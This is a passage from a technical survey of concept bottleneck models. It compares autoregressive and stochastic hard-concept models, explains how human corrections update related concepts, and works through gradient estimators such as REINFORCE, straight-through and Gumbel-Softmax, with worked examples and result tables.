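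Havasi and colleagues attribute the deterioration to leakage, since a correction overwrites whatever extra information a score contained. But corrections helped the soft independent model, which also passes on fractions. Its label predictor, like those of the hard models, learned from true zeros and ones, so each correction brings its input closer to its training data. A sequential or joint label predictor may never have received an exact 0 or 1. The comparison therefore supports independent training at least as much as it supports binary values.

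Binary values and independent training don't explain the autoregressive model's lead over the plain hard model, because both models use them. The autoregressive model started with better predictions, and it could also use each correction to update its predictions for the concepts that the person hadn't yet checked. The accuracy curves combine these two advantages.

Other methods can also spread a correction to related concepts. In *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024) train a separate module that adjusts the remaining concepts after an intervention. They aim to reduce the number of corrections each image needs.

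### Choosing which concept to check next

A person checking concepts one at a time would want to start with the most useful one. In 2020, Koh and colleagues asked whether models could choose, for each input, the concept with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one whose true value is expected to most reduce uncertainty about the label.

For the three imaginary birds, the best question is about the tail. "White tail" has a probability of 0.6, and learning its value removes 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the species on average. "Crest" and "striped wing" each have a probability of 0.7, and learning either one would remove 0.88 bits on average. When the species fully determines every concept, this average reduction equals the concept's entropy, which is highest for the concept whose probability is closest to 0.5.

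Vandenhirtz and colleagues always correct the concept whose probability is closest to 0.5. With their own models, which also capture correlations between concepts, accuracy on birds rose much faster than when they corrected concepts in random order. However, the rule depends on good probabilities, and it misses concepts that the model predicts wrongly with high confidence.

A model of the correlations also reduces the number of questions a person has to answer. If the person says that the imaginary bird's tail isn't white, the bird must belong to species A. A chain then gives "crest" and "striped wing" probabilities of 1, and the person can stop. The plain model still gives both a probability of 0.7, so under the same rule the person would have to answer questions about both. However, the chain must draw and weight a new set of lists after each answer.

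*Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) fixes the order of the concepts in advance instead. It ranks them by how relevant they are to the label and how little they overlap with higher-ranked concepts. It then trains separate label predictors for the first 8 concepts, the first 16 and so on. On a dataset of celebrity faces with 40 concepts, the model was almost always right after three corrections. A random order required about ten times as many corrections.

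Using separate label predictors also improved accuracy. After a person had corrected 16 bird concepts, a label predictor that received only those 16 was right 88.7% of the time, while the one that received all 112, most of them uncorrected, was right 83.0% of the time. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* attributes the difference to the second predictor's mixed input of soft predictions and hard corrections. A hard model avoids this mixture because its predicted and corrected concepts are both binary, but its uncorrected concepts can still be wrong.

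### Why the order of the chain can matter

In theory, the order of the concepts makes no difference. As *Efficient Monte Carlo Methods for Multi-Dimensional Learning with Classifier Chains* (2012) explains, the chain rule gives the same distribution for every order if the conditional probabilities are exact. A trained network only approximates them, and some are easier to learn than others.

*Tree-Based Dynamic Classifier Chains* (2021) describes a case in which the accuracy of the whole chain depends only on its first label. To illustrate, suppose that separate classifiers get "fur" wrong in 5% of photographs and "scales" wrong in 15%. In a chain, the second classifier trains on the true value of the first concept. It learns that the answer is always the opposite of that value, so it doesn't need the photograph.

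If "fur" comes first and the chain always takes the more probable value, both concepts are wrong in 5% of photographs. If "scales" comes first, both are wrong in 15%. Separate classifiers have an average error of 10%, and so does a chain whose order is chosen at random. The chain is better than separate classifiers only if it starts with the more reliable concept. Which concept is more reliable may differ between photographs, for example if one shows the animal's head and another shows only its tail.

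A strong network could avoid much of this problem. If exactly one of the two concepts is always present, visible scales are evidence against fur, and a good "fur" classifier would learn to use them. The order of prediction would then matter less because the first classifier would already use the evidence available to the second.

Errors can also accumulate in longer chains. Senge, del Coz and Hüllermeier (2019), in *Rectifying Classifier Chains for Multi-Label Classification*, point out that each classifier trains on true earlier labels but uses predicted ones when it makes its own prediction. If each prediction is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the jth classifier receives only correct labels with probability (1 − ε)^(j−1). With an error rate of 1%, that is 81% for the last of 22 concepts and 33% for the last of 112. Senge et al. expect real chains to do worse, since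 a mistake in the input makes another more likely.

To test this, Senge and colleagues trained chains in 500 random orders on three standard datasets and compared the error at each position with that of separate classifiers. On two datasets, the chains soon did worse than separate classifiers, and the gap grew along the chain. On the third, they did better at the first few positions and worse later. On artificial data with strongly related labels, chains did better when there were few labels but lost that advantage beyond about 15. Each artificial training set had only 50 examples, so the individual classifiers were probably weak.

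Havasi and colleagues' chains are longer than that and still improved on the plain hard model. One likely reason is that they use large networks and far more data. They also don't use just a single value for each concept. If "fur" has a probability of 0.6, it is present in about 60% of the lists and absent in the rest, so the less likely value still affects the prediction.

But sampling doesn't remove the mismatch between training and prediction. On the bird data, one unlikely draw can produce a partial list of concepts that matches no species, so the later networks receive a combination that wasn't in their training data.

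Trying every order isn't feasible. Six labels have 720 orders, 22 concepts have about 10²¹, and the number for 112 concepts has 183 digits. Read and colleagues list alternatives such as starting with the easiest labels, searching through a limited set of orders, and training several chains with random orders and combining their predictions. *Classifier Chain Networks for Multi-Label Classification* (2024) cites two large comparisons in which such combinations rank among the most accurate methods.

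A more flexible approach picks an order for each input. *Learning Context Dependent Label Permutations for Multi Label Classification* describes earlier work in which combining chains with input-specific orders consistently beat using one order for all inputs. The method could choose only among orders used in training, and it required a lot of computation.

These findings all come from multi-label classification, so they may not carry over directly to a CBM. Order could also affect concept accuracy and label accuracy differently. A poor order that causes several wrong concept predictions lowers concept accuracy, but the label may still be correct if the remaining concepts point to the right species.

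### The cost of working in sequence

On the warning score, Havasi and colleagues measured training times of 173.4 seconds per epoch for the autoregressive model and 27.0 for the plain hard one, or about 58 and 9 minutes over 20 epochs. On birds, the times were 83.2 and 51.0 seconds per epoch. The relative difference is smaller there because the large image network takes up much of the time in both models. The autoregressive bird model also trained for more epochs, so it needed about 4.6 hours in total, compared with 2.1 for the plain one. These times are approximate, since other work may have been running on the same machines.

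Handling concepts in sequence slows down prediction more than training. During training, the true earlier concepts are known, so a program can calculate the probabilities of all 112 bird concepts at once. During prediction, it has to work through the concepts in order because each one depends on those before it. It can process the 200 lists in parallel, but not the steps within each list. In Vandenhirtz and colleagues' implementation, training on the bird data took no longer per epoch than for a plain hard model, but prediction took 15 times as long.

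Slow sampling also limits how the model can be trained. Training the label predictor on the chain's own samples would require generating new concept lists throughout training. Vandenhirtz and colleagues say this is why autoregressive CBMs use independent training. As a result, the label predictor can't adapt to the concept predictor's mistakes.

Training the concept and label predictors separately may matter most when the concept annotations are unreliable. On a set of small images with 100 classes and 892 concepts annotated by CLIP, Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that the autoregressive model's performance dipped as they corrected concepts. They think a mismatch between the two predictors probably caused the dip. Models they trained jointly on binary draws didn't show it.

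## Can a hard model capture concept correlations without a sequence?

A hard model can capture many correlations in a single step if it predicts one joint distribution over all the concepts' logits. Vandenhirtz and colleagues built such a model, the stochastic CBM, in 2024. It predicts as fast as a plain hard model, and correcting one concept updates the related ones. In the original image tests, its more flexible version was about two percentage points more accurate than a plain hard model. Later tests were less consistent. Modeling correlations also can't make up for concepts missing from the list.

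### One distribution for all the logits

A plain concept predictor outputs one logit per concept. The stochastic CBM outputs a multivariate normal distribution over the whole list of logits, η:

η | x ~ N(μ(x), Σ(x)).

The mean μ(x) has one entry per concept. The covariance matrix Σ(x) describes how much each logit varies around its mean and which logits vary together. To make a prediction, the model draws a list of logits, turns each into a probability with the sigmoid, and draws a 0 or 1 for each concept. The label predictor, a single linear layer, receives only these binary values. The model repeats this 100 times and averages the label predictions.

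The model samples all the correlated concept logits at once. It writes their covariance matrix Σ as LLᵀ, where L is a triangular matrix, and computes the logits as η = μ + Lε, where ε is a list of independent standard normal draws. This takes one matrix multiplication, so the model avoids the autoregressive model's 15-fold slowdown at prediction.

Because sampling is fast, the concept and label predictors can train jointly, using an approximate gradient for the binary draws. The loss combines a concept term, a label term and a penalty on the off-diagonal entries of Σ⁻¹. A zero in that matrix means two logits are unrelated once all the others are known, so the penalty discourages links that the data doesn't support.

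Vandenhirtz and colleagues tested one version that learns a single covariance matrix for the whole dataset and another that predicts a new matrix for each input. Suppose most birds with a yellow body also have a yellow crown. A shared matrix links the two concepts equally strongly in every photograph, including one of a male American goldfinch, which has a yellow body and a black cap in summer. A per-input matrix can weaken the link for birds that look like goldfinches. The shared matrix is easier to inspect, since one chart shows all the correlations it has learned, but Vandenhirtz and colleagues recommend the per-input version by default.

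In either version, the covariance describes only the uncertainty that remains after the model has processed the image. Two concepts may nearly always occur together in the dataset, but if a photograph clearly shows both, their logits don't need to vary together.

A normal distribution over the logits can't express every pattern that a chain can. For the blurred animal that has either fur or scales, suppose the two logits are always negatives of each other, with a mean of 0. If each logit has a variance of 1, 59% of the draws contain exactly one of the two concepts, compared with 50% for a plain hard model and 100% for an ideal chain. The figure rises to 92% if the variance is 100. Once the logits are fixed, each concept is drawn independently as 0 or 1, so the model can rule out a combination only if the logits are far from zero.

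The covariance also describes concepts only in pairs. Suppose two concepts are independent, each with a probability of 0.5, and a third is present when exactly one of them is. Any two of the three are then independent, so all the covariances are zero and the model draws the concepts independently, whereas a chain could learn the rule. Vandenhirtz and colleagues consider the covariance, which is simpler, less prone to overfitting and easier to scale.

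### How one correction moves the other logits

When a person corrects some concepts, the model uses the standard formula for conditioning a normal distribution. If S is the set of corrected concepts, R is the rest and η′ contains the corrected logits, the remaining logits have the mean and covariance

μ̄_R = μ_R + Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ (η′_S − μ_S),

Σ̄_RR = Σ_RR − Σ_RS Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_SR.

Suppose a photograph shows a yellow warbler in poor light. The logit for "yellow body" has a mean of −1 and the logit for "yellow crown" has a mean of −0.5. Both have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. A birder confirms that the body is yellow, which moves the first logit to +1. The mean of the second becomes

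−0.5 + (0.8/1) × (1 − (−1)) = 1.1.

At the mean logit, the probability of a yellow crown rises from 0.38 to 0.75. The variance of the logit falls from 1 to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, because the correction removes some of the uncertainty about the crown. Averaged over the logit's distribution, the probability rises from about 0.40 to 0.74. A plain hard model would leave this probability unchanged.

Unlike the autoregressive model's reweighting, the formula works the same way whichever concept the person corrects, and it doesn't need samples that agree with the correction.

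However, the formula needs a logit for the corrected concept, and a probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite logit. Koh and colleagues' rule uses a percentile of the training logits instead, but this can move the logit in the wrong direction. If the 95th percentile is 3 and the model has already predicted 4, confirming that the concept is present lowers its logit by 1, which makes concepts that usually occur with it less likely.

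Vandenhirtz and colleagues instead choose the logits that best fit the person's answers within a 99% confidence region around the prediction, and they let each logit move only toward the person's answer. A single concept's logit shifts by 2.58 standard deviations. In the warbler example, the "yellow body" logit would move to 1.58 instead of 1, and the probability of a yellow crown at the new mean would be 0.83. The label predictor still receives exactly 1 for "yellow body", because the chosen logit only updates the other concepts.

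This rule worked better than the percentiles in their tests on birds. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, 2025) later compared four rules on the same dataset and found that none was consistently best. Using a probability very close to 0 or 1 often gave the best label accuracy, while the confidence region often gave the best concept accuracy.

*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores et al., 2025) argues that the stochastic CBM learns associations rather than causes, which makes it vulnerable to spurious correlations. If most yellow birds in the training data happened to be photographed on branches, confirming "yellow" would also raise the model's estimate that "branch" is present.

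Chen and Zhao's model, described in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2026), instead spreads corrections along a causal graph, which someone must supply or an algorithm must estimate. It outperformed five other models only slightly on most ordinary test sets, but substantially when the test images differed from the training images.

Associations are sometimes the right basis for a correction. In a causal model, setting "smoker" to 1 makes lung cancer more likely, but setting "lung cancer" to 1 doesn't make smoking more likely. A person who corrects a concept, however, is usually reporting an observation, and a diagnosis of lung cancer is evidence that the patient smoked. The objection to using associations is therefore strongest when correlations in the training data don't hold for new inputs.

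### The ten-seed comparison

Vandenhirtz and colleagues trained each model ten times from different random starting points. They tested on CUB, with all 112 concepts, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten everyday classes. For CIFAR-10, a language model wrote the 143 concepts and CLIP annotated them. The table gives average accuracies, including those of the vector-based CEM.

| Model | CUB, label | CUB, per concept | CIFAR-10, label | CIFAR-10, per concept |
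| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain hard | 67.72% | 94.97% | 69.73% | 85.51% |
| Autoregressive | 69.24% | 95.33% | 68.88% | 85.31% |
| CEM | 69.60% | 95.12% | 72.24% | 85.12% |
| Stochastic, shared covariance | 68.19% | 94.99% | 70.74% | 85.86% |
| Stochastic, per-input covariance | 69.87% | 95.22% | 71.66% | 86.00% |

On birds, the top three label accuracies are within 0.7 points of each other, and Vandenhirtz and colleagues conclude only that their model is on par with the others. On CIFAR-10, the autoregressive model is less accurate than the plain hard model. CEM has the best label accuracy there but the worst concept accuracy, and Vandenhirtz and colleagues suggest this may be a sign of leakage.

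The autoregressive model was trained independently and all the others jointly, and Vandenhirtz and colleagues attribute its low score on CIFAR-10 to this difference. The score therefore isn't clear evidence against predicting concepts in sequence.

The stochastic models had a clearer advantage after corrections. When the researchers corrected the most uncertain concepts first, both versions gained concept accuracy much faster than the other models, and their label accuracy was highest after a few corrections. The autoregressive model matched or overtook them only when nearly all the concepts had been corrected. At that point, the label predictor received almost only true values, which the autoregressive model's label predictor had been trained on, and correlations hardly mattered.

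More accurate probabilities may also have helped, because the probabilities determine which concept to check next. On the bird dataset, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies was 1.85 percentage points for the per-input model, 2.44 for the plain hard model and 2.73 for the autoregressive one. The stochastic models also stayed ahead when the researchers corrected concepts in random order, but on CIFAR-10 the first few of these corrections improved the concept predictions without a corresponding improvement in the label predictions.

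The covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of concepts, which limits how far the method can scale. A matrix for 112 concepts has 6,328 distinct entries, and one for 892 concepts has 398,278. On CIFAR-100, with 892 concepts, the stochastic models still did best after corrections, but Vandenhirtz and colleagues had to reduce the number of draws during training from 100 to 10 to save memory.

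### Comparisons with fewer concepts

The 2024 table doesn't include an ordinary soft CBM, so it can't show whether modelling correlations closes the gap between hard and soft concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* includes one, but uses deliberately incomplete concept sets. With 64 of the CIFAR-10 concepts, label accuracy was 73.8% for the soft model, 68.9% for the autoregressive model and 62.3% for the stochastic model. The stochastic model also came last on birds. But on AwA2, with 20 of 85 concepts, it did best, with 91.8% against 91.1% for the soft model and 89.9% for the autoregressive model.

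The three models' per-concept accuracies were within about half a percentage point of each other on every dataset, so differences in average concept accuracy don't explain these results. Leakage could explain the soft model's lead on CIFAR-10, but not why the stochastic model did so much worse than the autoregressive one there, even though it had done better in 2024.

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of missing concepts more directly. The team, which includes three of the stochastic CBM's original developers, trained each model three times on the full concept lists and on much shorter ones. The last row of the table shows how well a linear classifier predicts the label from the true concepts.

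| Model | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain hard | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Stochastic | 71.3% | 49.0% | 91.9% | 68.4% |
| CEM | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Stochastic with residual variables | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |
| True concepts, linear classifier | 100.0% | 84.9% | 100.0% | 76.2% |

With the shorter lists, the stochastic model gained about one point over the plain hard model on birds and almost nothing on AwA2, as expected if correlations can't supply information the lists lack.

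The stochastic CBM could leak information, because joint training and averaging over draws could together let extra information encoded in the concept probabilities reach the label. But with nine AwA2 concepts, its accuracy stayed below the 76.2% achievable from the true concepts, while CEM's was far above it. Some leakage may still have occurred, but the binary draws evidently passed on much less extra information than CEM's vectors.

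Marcou and colleagues recover the lost accuracy with 20 residual variables, similar to the latent concepts in Havasi and colleagues' side-channel. The logits of these variables and the concepts share a joint normal distribution, so correcting a concept can also change the residual variables. The training loss also penalises wrong labels predicted after all the concepts are replaced by their true values. This penalty matters when the side-channel is large. Without it, correcting concepts in a model with 500 residual variables left the label accuracy on the shorter bird list almost unchanged.

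### Adding the distribution to a trained model

Hoffmann and colleagues showed how to add a covariance matrix to an existing hard CBM without fully retraining it. They keep the model's concept and label predictors fixed, use its logits as the means, and train only a small module that supplies the covariance. Switching the module off restores the original predictions exactly. They suggest this could be useful in medicine, where a regulator may already have approved the original model.

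They tested the method only on CUB. The table gives label accuracy without corrections and the area under the correction curve, which is roughly the average label accuracy as the number of corrected concepts rises from none to all.

| Model | Label accuracy | Area under correction curve | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain hard | 67.4% | 95.5% | 120 min |
| Stochastic, shared covariance | 65.5% | 96.7% | 136 min |
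| Post-hoc, shared covariance | 68.4% | 96.8% | 12 min |
| Post-hoc, shared, trained with corrections | 68.2% | 97.0% | 235 min |
| Stochastic, per-input covariance | 68.6% | 96.5% | 136 min |
| Post-hoc, per-input covariance | 68.7% | 96.7% | 11 min |

The post-hoc models improved on the plain hard model by about one point before corrections and by slightly more over the whole correction curve. The fully trained model with a shared covariance was about two points less accurate than the plain hard model before corrections, although it had been slightly more accurate in 2024. Differences of one or two points between these models may therefore depend on details of training.

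Over the first few corrections, the post-hoc models trained without corrections improved more slowly than the fully trained stochastic models, which the area under the curve does not show. These early corrections matter because a person is unlikely to check more than a few concepts per image. Simulating corrections during training helped, but it took longer than training a stochastic model from scratch. Even the 12-minute version saves time only if a trained CBM already exists, because training the CBM first brings the total to 132 minutes.

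## How can a network be trained through a binary concept layer?

Training adjusts each weight in a network according to how a slight change in it would affect the loss. A slight change in a binary concept's logit almost never changes the concept's value, so the label loss gives the concept predictor no useful gradient. Independent training avoids this problem because it doesn't use the label loss to train the concept predictor. Joint training needs a substitute for the missing gradient, and the usual substitutes are either noisy or biased. No published experiment appears to compare these substitutes in a CBM under equal conditions, so the evidence on their strengths comes mostly from theory and other kinds of network.

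### Why the label loss can't get through

Let z be a concept's logit, b its binary value and L the label loss. The chain rule gives

dL/dz = (dL/db) × (db/dz).

Thresholding sets b to 1 if the logit z is above 0, and to 0 otherwise. If the logit for "fur" rises from 0.4 to 0.5, b stays at 1. The derivative db/dz is 0 everywhere except at z = 0, where it doesn't exist. The label loss therefore gives the concept predictor a gradient of 0, however wrong the predicted label is.

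The rest of the model can still learn, because the label predictor's weights come after the binary step and the concept loss uses the probability from before it. When a thresholded model is trained "jointly" without any further technique, the concept predictor learns only from the concept annotations, while the label predictor adapts to its outputs. This amounts to sequential training with both stages running at once.

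Havasi and colleagues trained their named concepts independently, but the latent concepts in their side-channel have no annotations, so only the label loss can train them. Vandenhirtz and colleagues wanted the label gradient to train the named concepts too, so that the two predictors could adjust to each other.

Sampling a concept with probability p doesn't remove the step, because each draw is still 0 or 1. However, the expected loss changes smoothly with p:

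E[L(b)] = p L(1) + (1 − p) L(0).

For one concept, the expected loss has derivative L(1) − L(0) with respect to p, the probability that the concept is 1. L(1) and L(0) are the losses when the concept is set to 1 and 0, so the exact gradient takes two evaluations of the label predictor. For K concepts, the expected loss is a sum over all 2^K lists of concept values. Ten concepts give 1,024 lists, but the 112 bird concepts give far too many to sum. Vandenhirtz and colleagues average over random draws, which estimates the loss but not its gradient.

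### REINFORCE

REINFORCE, a method that Ronald Williams published in 1992, rewrites the gradient of an expected loss as another expected value:

∇E[L(b)] = E[L(b) ∇log p(b)].

The identity ∇p(b) = p(b) ∇log p(b), where p(b) is the probability of drawing concept values b, makes it possible to estimate the gradient without differentiating the binary step. The model draws concept values several times, multiplies the loss for each draw by the gradient of that draw's log probability, and averages the results. This estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value equals the true gradient.

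Suppose the label loss for one concept is L(b) = (b − 0.45)², and p is the probability that b = 1. The loss is 0.3025 when b = 1 and 0.2025 when b = 0, so the gradient of the expected loss with respect to p is 0.10, and the expected loss is lowest at p = 0. If p is currently 0.3, REINFORCE estimates the gradient as 0.3025/0.3 = 1.01 in 30% of draws and −0.2025/0.7 = −0.29 in the other 70%. These estimates average 0.10, but most draws give a negative estimate, which moves p away from 0.

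The noise gets worse with more concepts. If the label loss is the sum of 112 such terms, it totals about 26, and REINFORCE uses this total in the estimate for every concept. Each concept's estimate then has a standard deviation of about 57, compared with a true gradient of 0.10. Subtracting the average loss first, known as a baseline, cuts the standard deviation to about 1.1 without changing the mean of the estimate, but this is still eleven times the true gradient.

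Havasi and colleagues used REINFORCE for their latent concepts because it is unbiased and, in their view, works well with few dimensions, but their bird model had almost as many latent concepts as named ones. Their formula has no baseline, but it uses the predicted probability of the correct label instead of the loss. This probability can't exceed 1, so unlike the total in the example, it doesn't grow with the number of concepts.

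### The straight-through estimator

The straight-through estimator, which Yoshua Bengio and others described in 2013, uses the binary value in the forward pass and ignores the binary step in the backward pass. It treats db/dp as 1, so the estimated gradient in p is simply dL/db at the value drawn. For the logit, the sigmoid's derivative adds a factor:

dL/dz ≈ (dL/db) × p(1 − p).

This takes one forward and one backward pass. Each concept also gets its own slope instead of sharing the total loss. In the example with 112 terms, the standard deviation for one concept is 0.92 when p = 0.3, compared with 57 for REINFORCE without a baseline.

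The price is bias. The slope of (b − 0.45)² is 2(b − 0.45), which is 1.1 at b = 1 and −0.9 at b = 0. The average straight-through gradient is therefore

1.1p − 0.9(1 − p) = 2p − 0.9,

while the true gradient is 0.10 for every p. Below p = 0.45 the estimate is negative and training raises p. Above 0.45 it is positive and training lowers p. Training settles at p = 0.45, where the expected loss is 0.2475, although p = 0 would give 0.2025.

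The expression 2p − 0.9 is also the derivative of (p − 0.45)², the loss of a model that passes on the probability itself. For this loss, the straight-through estimator therefore trains the hard model as if it were soft. A cut-off of 0.5 at test time would turn the learned probability of 0.45 into 0, the better of the two binary values, but a model that samples would output a 1 in 45% of draws.

Thresholding during training causes a different problem. While p is below 0.5, b is 0 and the slope of −0.9 pushes p up. Once p passes 0.5, b becomes 1 and the slope of 1.1 pushes p back down. The probability hovers around 0.5 and the concept keeps flipping, so its final value depends on when training stops. Kalampalikis and colleagues use this version of the estimator in their hard model, which rounds each probability to 0 or 1. Their concept loss, which the example leaves out, adds a push away from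 0.5.

The bias vanishes if the loss is linear in b. For L(b) = α + βb, the slope and the true difference L(1) − L(0) both equal β. A bit satisfies b² = b, so the quadratic loss in the example equals 0.2025 + 0.10b whenever b is 0 or 1. This linear form gives a straight-through gradient of exactly 0.10. The two formulas agree on every value the model can produce, so the estimator's error comes entirely from how the loss curves between 0 and 1.

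A real label predictor produces curved losses. Suppose the label is 1 and the label predictor is a logistic regression with a weight of 4 on the concept and no bias, so the loss is ln(1 + e^(−4b)). The true gradient is −0.67. The slope is −2 at b = 0 and −0.07 at b = 1, so the straight-through estimate averages −1.81 when p = 0.1 and −0.26 when p = 0.9. With two labels and a logistic regression, the slope never changes sign, so the error affects only the size of the step. With 200 species, the slope can change sign, as in the quadratic example.

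*Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) attributes the bias to a first-order approximation, in which the estimator predicts the loss at one value from the slope at the other. ReinMax, a 2023 method, averages the slopes at both values. The result is exact for the quadratic loss, at (1.1 − 0.9)/2 = 0.10, but not for the logistic loss, where it is −1.04.

ReinMax's gradient estimates are also noisier. Wang and Bui compared the methods on a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a short code, here made of categorical variables, and then reconstructs the data. After 50 epochs, the standard deviation of the gradient estimates was 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for the straight-through estimator. They propose two lower-variance versions of ReinMax and report that both train such autoencoders better than the original.

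### Relaxed bits and temperature

Another approach replaces the bit with a number between 0 and 1 during training. It relies on a different way of drawing the bit. If u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, then n = ln u − ln(1 − u) follows a logistic distribution, and z + n is positive with probability σ(z). Setting b to 1 when z + n is positive, and to 0 otherwise, therefore draws the bit with the correct probability. All the randomness is in n, which doesn't depend on the network's weights.

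The relaxed version replaces the step with a sigmoid:

s = σ((z + n)/τ).

The temperature τ sets how steep the sigmoid is. Eric Jang and others call this construction Gumbel-Softmax, and *The Concrete Distribution* (2016) presents it as the Concrete distribution. Both cover variables with any number of categories, and a bit is the case with two.

The table shows how temperature affects a concept with a logit of 0.4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.60. The second column gives the relaxed value when the noise n is 0.6.

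| Temperature | Relaxed value for n = 0.6 | Draws between 0.05 and 0.95 | Steepest slope of s in z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.73 | 89% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 61% | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 14% | 2.5 |

At a high temperature, most draws give a useful gradient, but the relaxed values are often far from 0 and 1, so training optimizes a different objective from the binary model's. Lowering the temperature makes the values nearly binary and reduces this bias, but it also makes the gradient noisier, because most draws then have a slope close to 0 and the few that land near the step have a very large one.

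Straight-through Gumbel-Softmax combines the two ideas. It passes the true bit forward and uses the relaxed value's slope on the way back:

dL/dz ≈ (dL/db) × s(1 − s)/τ.

Vandenhirtz and colleagues trained both their stochastic CBM and their plain hard baseline with it. In the stochastic model, the gradient through the normally distributed logits is exact, and only the final step to 0 or 1 needs the approximation.

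Wang and Bui say that a small temperature gives the method low bias and high variance. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out that, unlike the plain relaxation, the method doesn't become unbiased as the relaxation gets sharper, although it avoids the plain version's steep trade-off between bias and variance.

The two examples above show how both can be right. As τ approaches 0, only draws close to the step contribute to the gradient, and half of them have b = 0 and half b = 1. The average gradient in p is then the mean of the two end slopes. For the quadratic loss this mean is 0.10, which equals the exact gradient, so the bias disappears. For the logistic loss it is −1.04, while the exact gradient is −0.67, and no temperature near 0 removes the difference.

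### Training on fractions, testing on bits

A model can also train on the relaxed values alone and switch to binary values at test time. *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models* (2023) uses one relaxed draw per training example at τ = 0.1 and binary draws at test time. *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) does the same. In these models, the binary values are gates that determine whether each concept counts for a given image.

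If the concept values are relaxed during training, the label predictor can learn to use information that is lost when the values are made binary at test time. With the earlier "fur" and "tail" code for cats and dogs, a label predictor that compares one relaxed draw of each concept names the right animal 63% of the time, compared with 55% for one binary draw of each.

The 63% is the same at every temperature because dividing both noisy logits by τ doesn't change which is larger. A low temperature only moves the difference into decimals that a network has trouble using. The noise weakens the code, but joint training can compensate by pushing the two scores further apart.

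The training loss can also be lower than any binary model could achieve. With the quadratic loss, τ = 1 and p = 0.5, the relaxed value is uniform between 0 and 1, and the average loss is 0.086. Binary draws with the same p average 0.2525, and the best possible bit gives 0.2025. At τ = 0.1, the relaxed loss at p = 0.5 is 0.228, which is above 0.2025, so training correctly favors p = 0.

One remedy is to retrain the label predictor after switching to binary values. *Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026) trains gates on relaxed values at τ = 0.1, freezes them, applies a threshold, and then retrains the label predictor on the result. This lets the predictor adapt to the binary gates, although the gates themselves were still trained on relaxed values.

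The formula may contain a further mismatch. In *The Concrete Distribution*, the noise is added to the logit (the logarithm of the odds). *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models* prints the logarithm of the probability instead, as do Panousis and Marcos. Under the printed formula, the value of a gate with a probability of 0.5 would exceed one half in only a third of relaxed draws, but the gate would open in half of the binary ones. This may be a slip in notation, and it makes almost no difference for gates with probabilities near 0.

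### What the label loss does to a concept's meaning

With a gradient estimator, the label loss can change what a binary concept means. A latent concept gets its meaning entirely from this loss. A named concept is also trained to match its annotation, and λ, the weight of the concept loss, determines how closely it does so when the two objectives conflict.

Suppose a photograph shows fur, but the label loss would be 0.10 lower if "fur" were 0. The expected joint loss, apart from a constant, is

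0.10p − λ ln p.

For λ below 0.10, the minimum is at p = λ/0.10. With λ = 0.01, as in Koh and colleagues' bird model, p is 0.10, so the model would output "no fur" in 90% of draws for an animal that visibly has fur. With λ = 0.05, p is 0.5. When λ is 0.10 or higher, the concept loss is strong enough to move the minimum to p = 1.

If the label loss would fall by Δ instead of 0.10, the minimum is at p = λ/Δ. p never reaches 0, because the concept loss, −ln p, grows without limit as p approaches 0, but with a small λ the concept can be wrong most of the time. These mistakes can carry information about the label, as in the earlier example of flipped "tail" values.

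Vandenhirtz and colleagues' model with a per-input covariance gives the label loss and the summed concept losses equal weight, which corresponds to λ = 1. By the same calculation, p falls below 1 only if flipping a concept reduces the label loss by more than 1. Resolving a tie between two equally likely labels reduces it by only 0.69, so that alone wouldn't be enough to favor a false concept, but a flip that helps to separate many species could reduce it by more than 1.

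The estimator affects this balance too. In the fur example, with the quadratic label loss and λ = 0.01, the straight-through estimator settles at p = 0.46 instead of 0.10. Its bias helps preserve the concept's meaning in this case, but with a different curve it could do the opposite. These calculations consider only one photograph, whereas a network uses the same weights for all of them.

In *Sparse Concept Bottleneck Models*, Semenov, Ivanov and colleagues (2024) keep the label gradient out of the concept layer. They add two layers to CLIP and use a separate optimiser for each. The label loss trains only the last layer, while the concept layer learns from a contrastive loss, which rewards matching pairs of items and penalises mismatched ones. This loss uses no concept annotations, so training does not check whether a concept is present in an image.

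### Comparisons inside concept bottleneck models

Semenov and colleagues' results come closest to testing Gumbel noise in a CBM. Their Sparse-CBM adds Gumbel noise to the contrastive loss, along with a temperature that decreases during training. The table compares its label accuracy with that of the same architecture trained with an ordinary contrastive loss or with an ℓ₁ penalty, which pushes weights towards 0.

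| Training of the concept layer | CUB | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contrastive loss with Gumbel noise | 80.0% | 91.2% | 74.9% | 71.6% |
| ℓ₁ penalty | 74.9% | 85.1% | 73.2% | 71.0% |
| Contrastive loss | 67.0% | 84.8% | 68.5% | 70.2% |

The version with Gumbel noise did best on all four datasets, and on birds it beat the ordinary contrastive loss by 13 percentage points. However, the noise enters the loss, and the final layer still receives real-valued scores. The bird model also has 926 concepts and is slightly more accurate than a linear classifier applied directly to CLIP's output, at 79.3%. The results are therefore little evidence about training through binary concepts. Semenov and colleagues do report that "hard" sampling, which makes each draw exactly one-hot, tends to harm accuracy.

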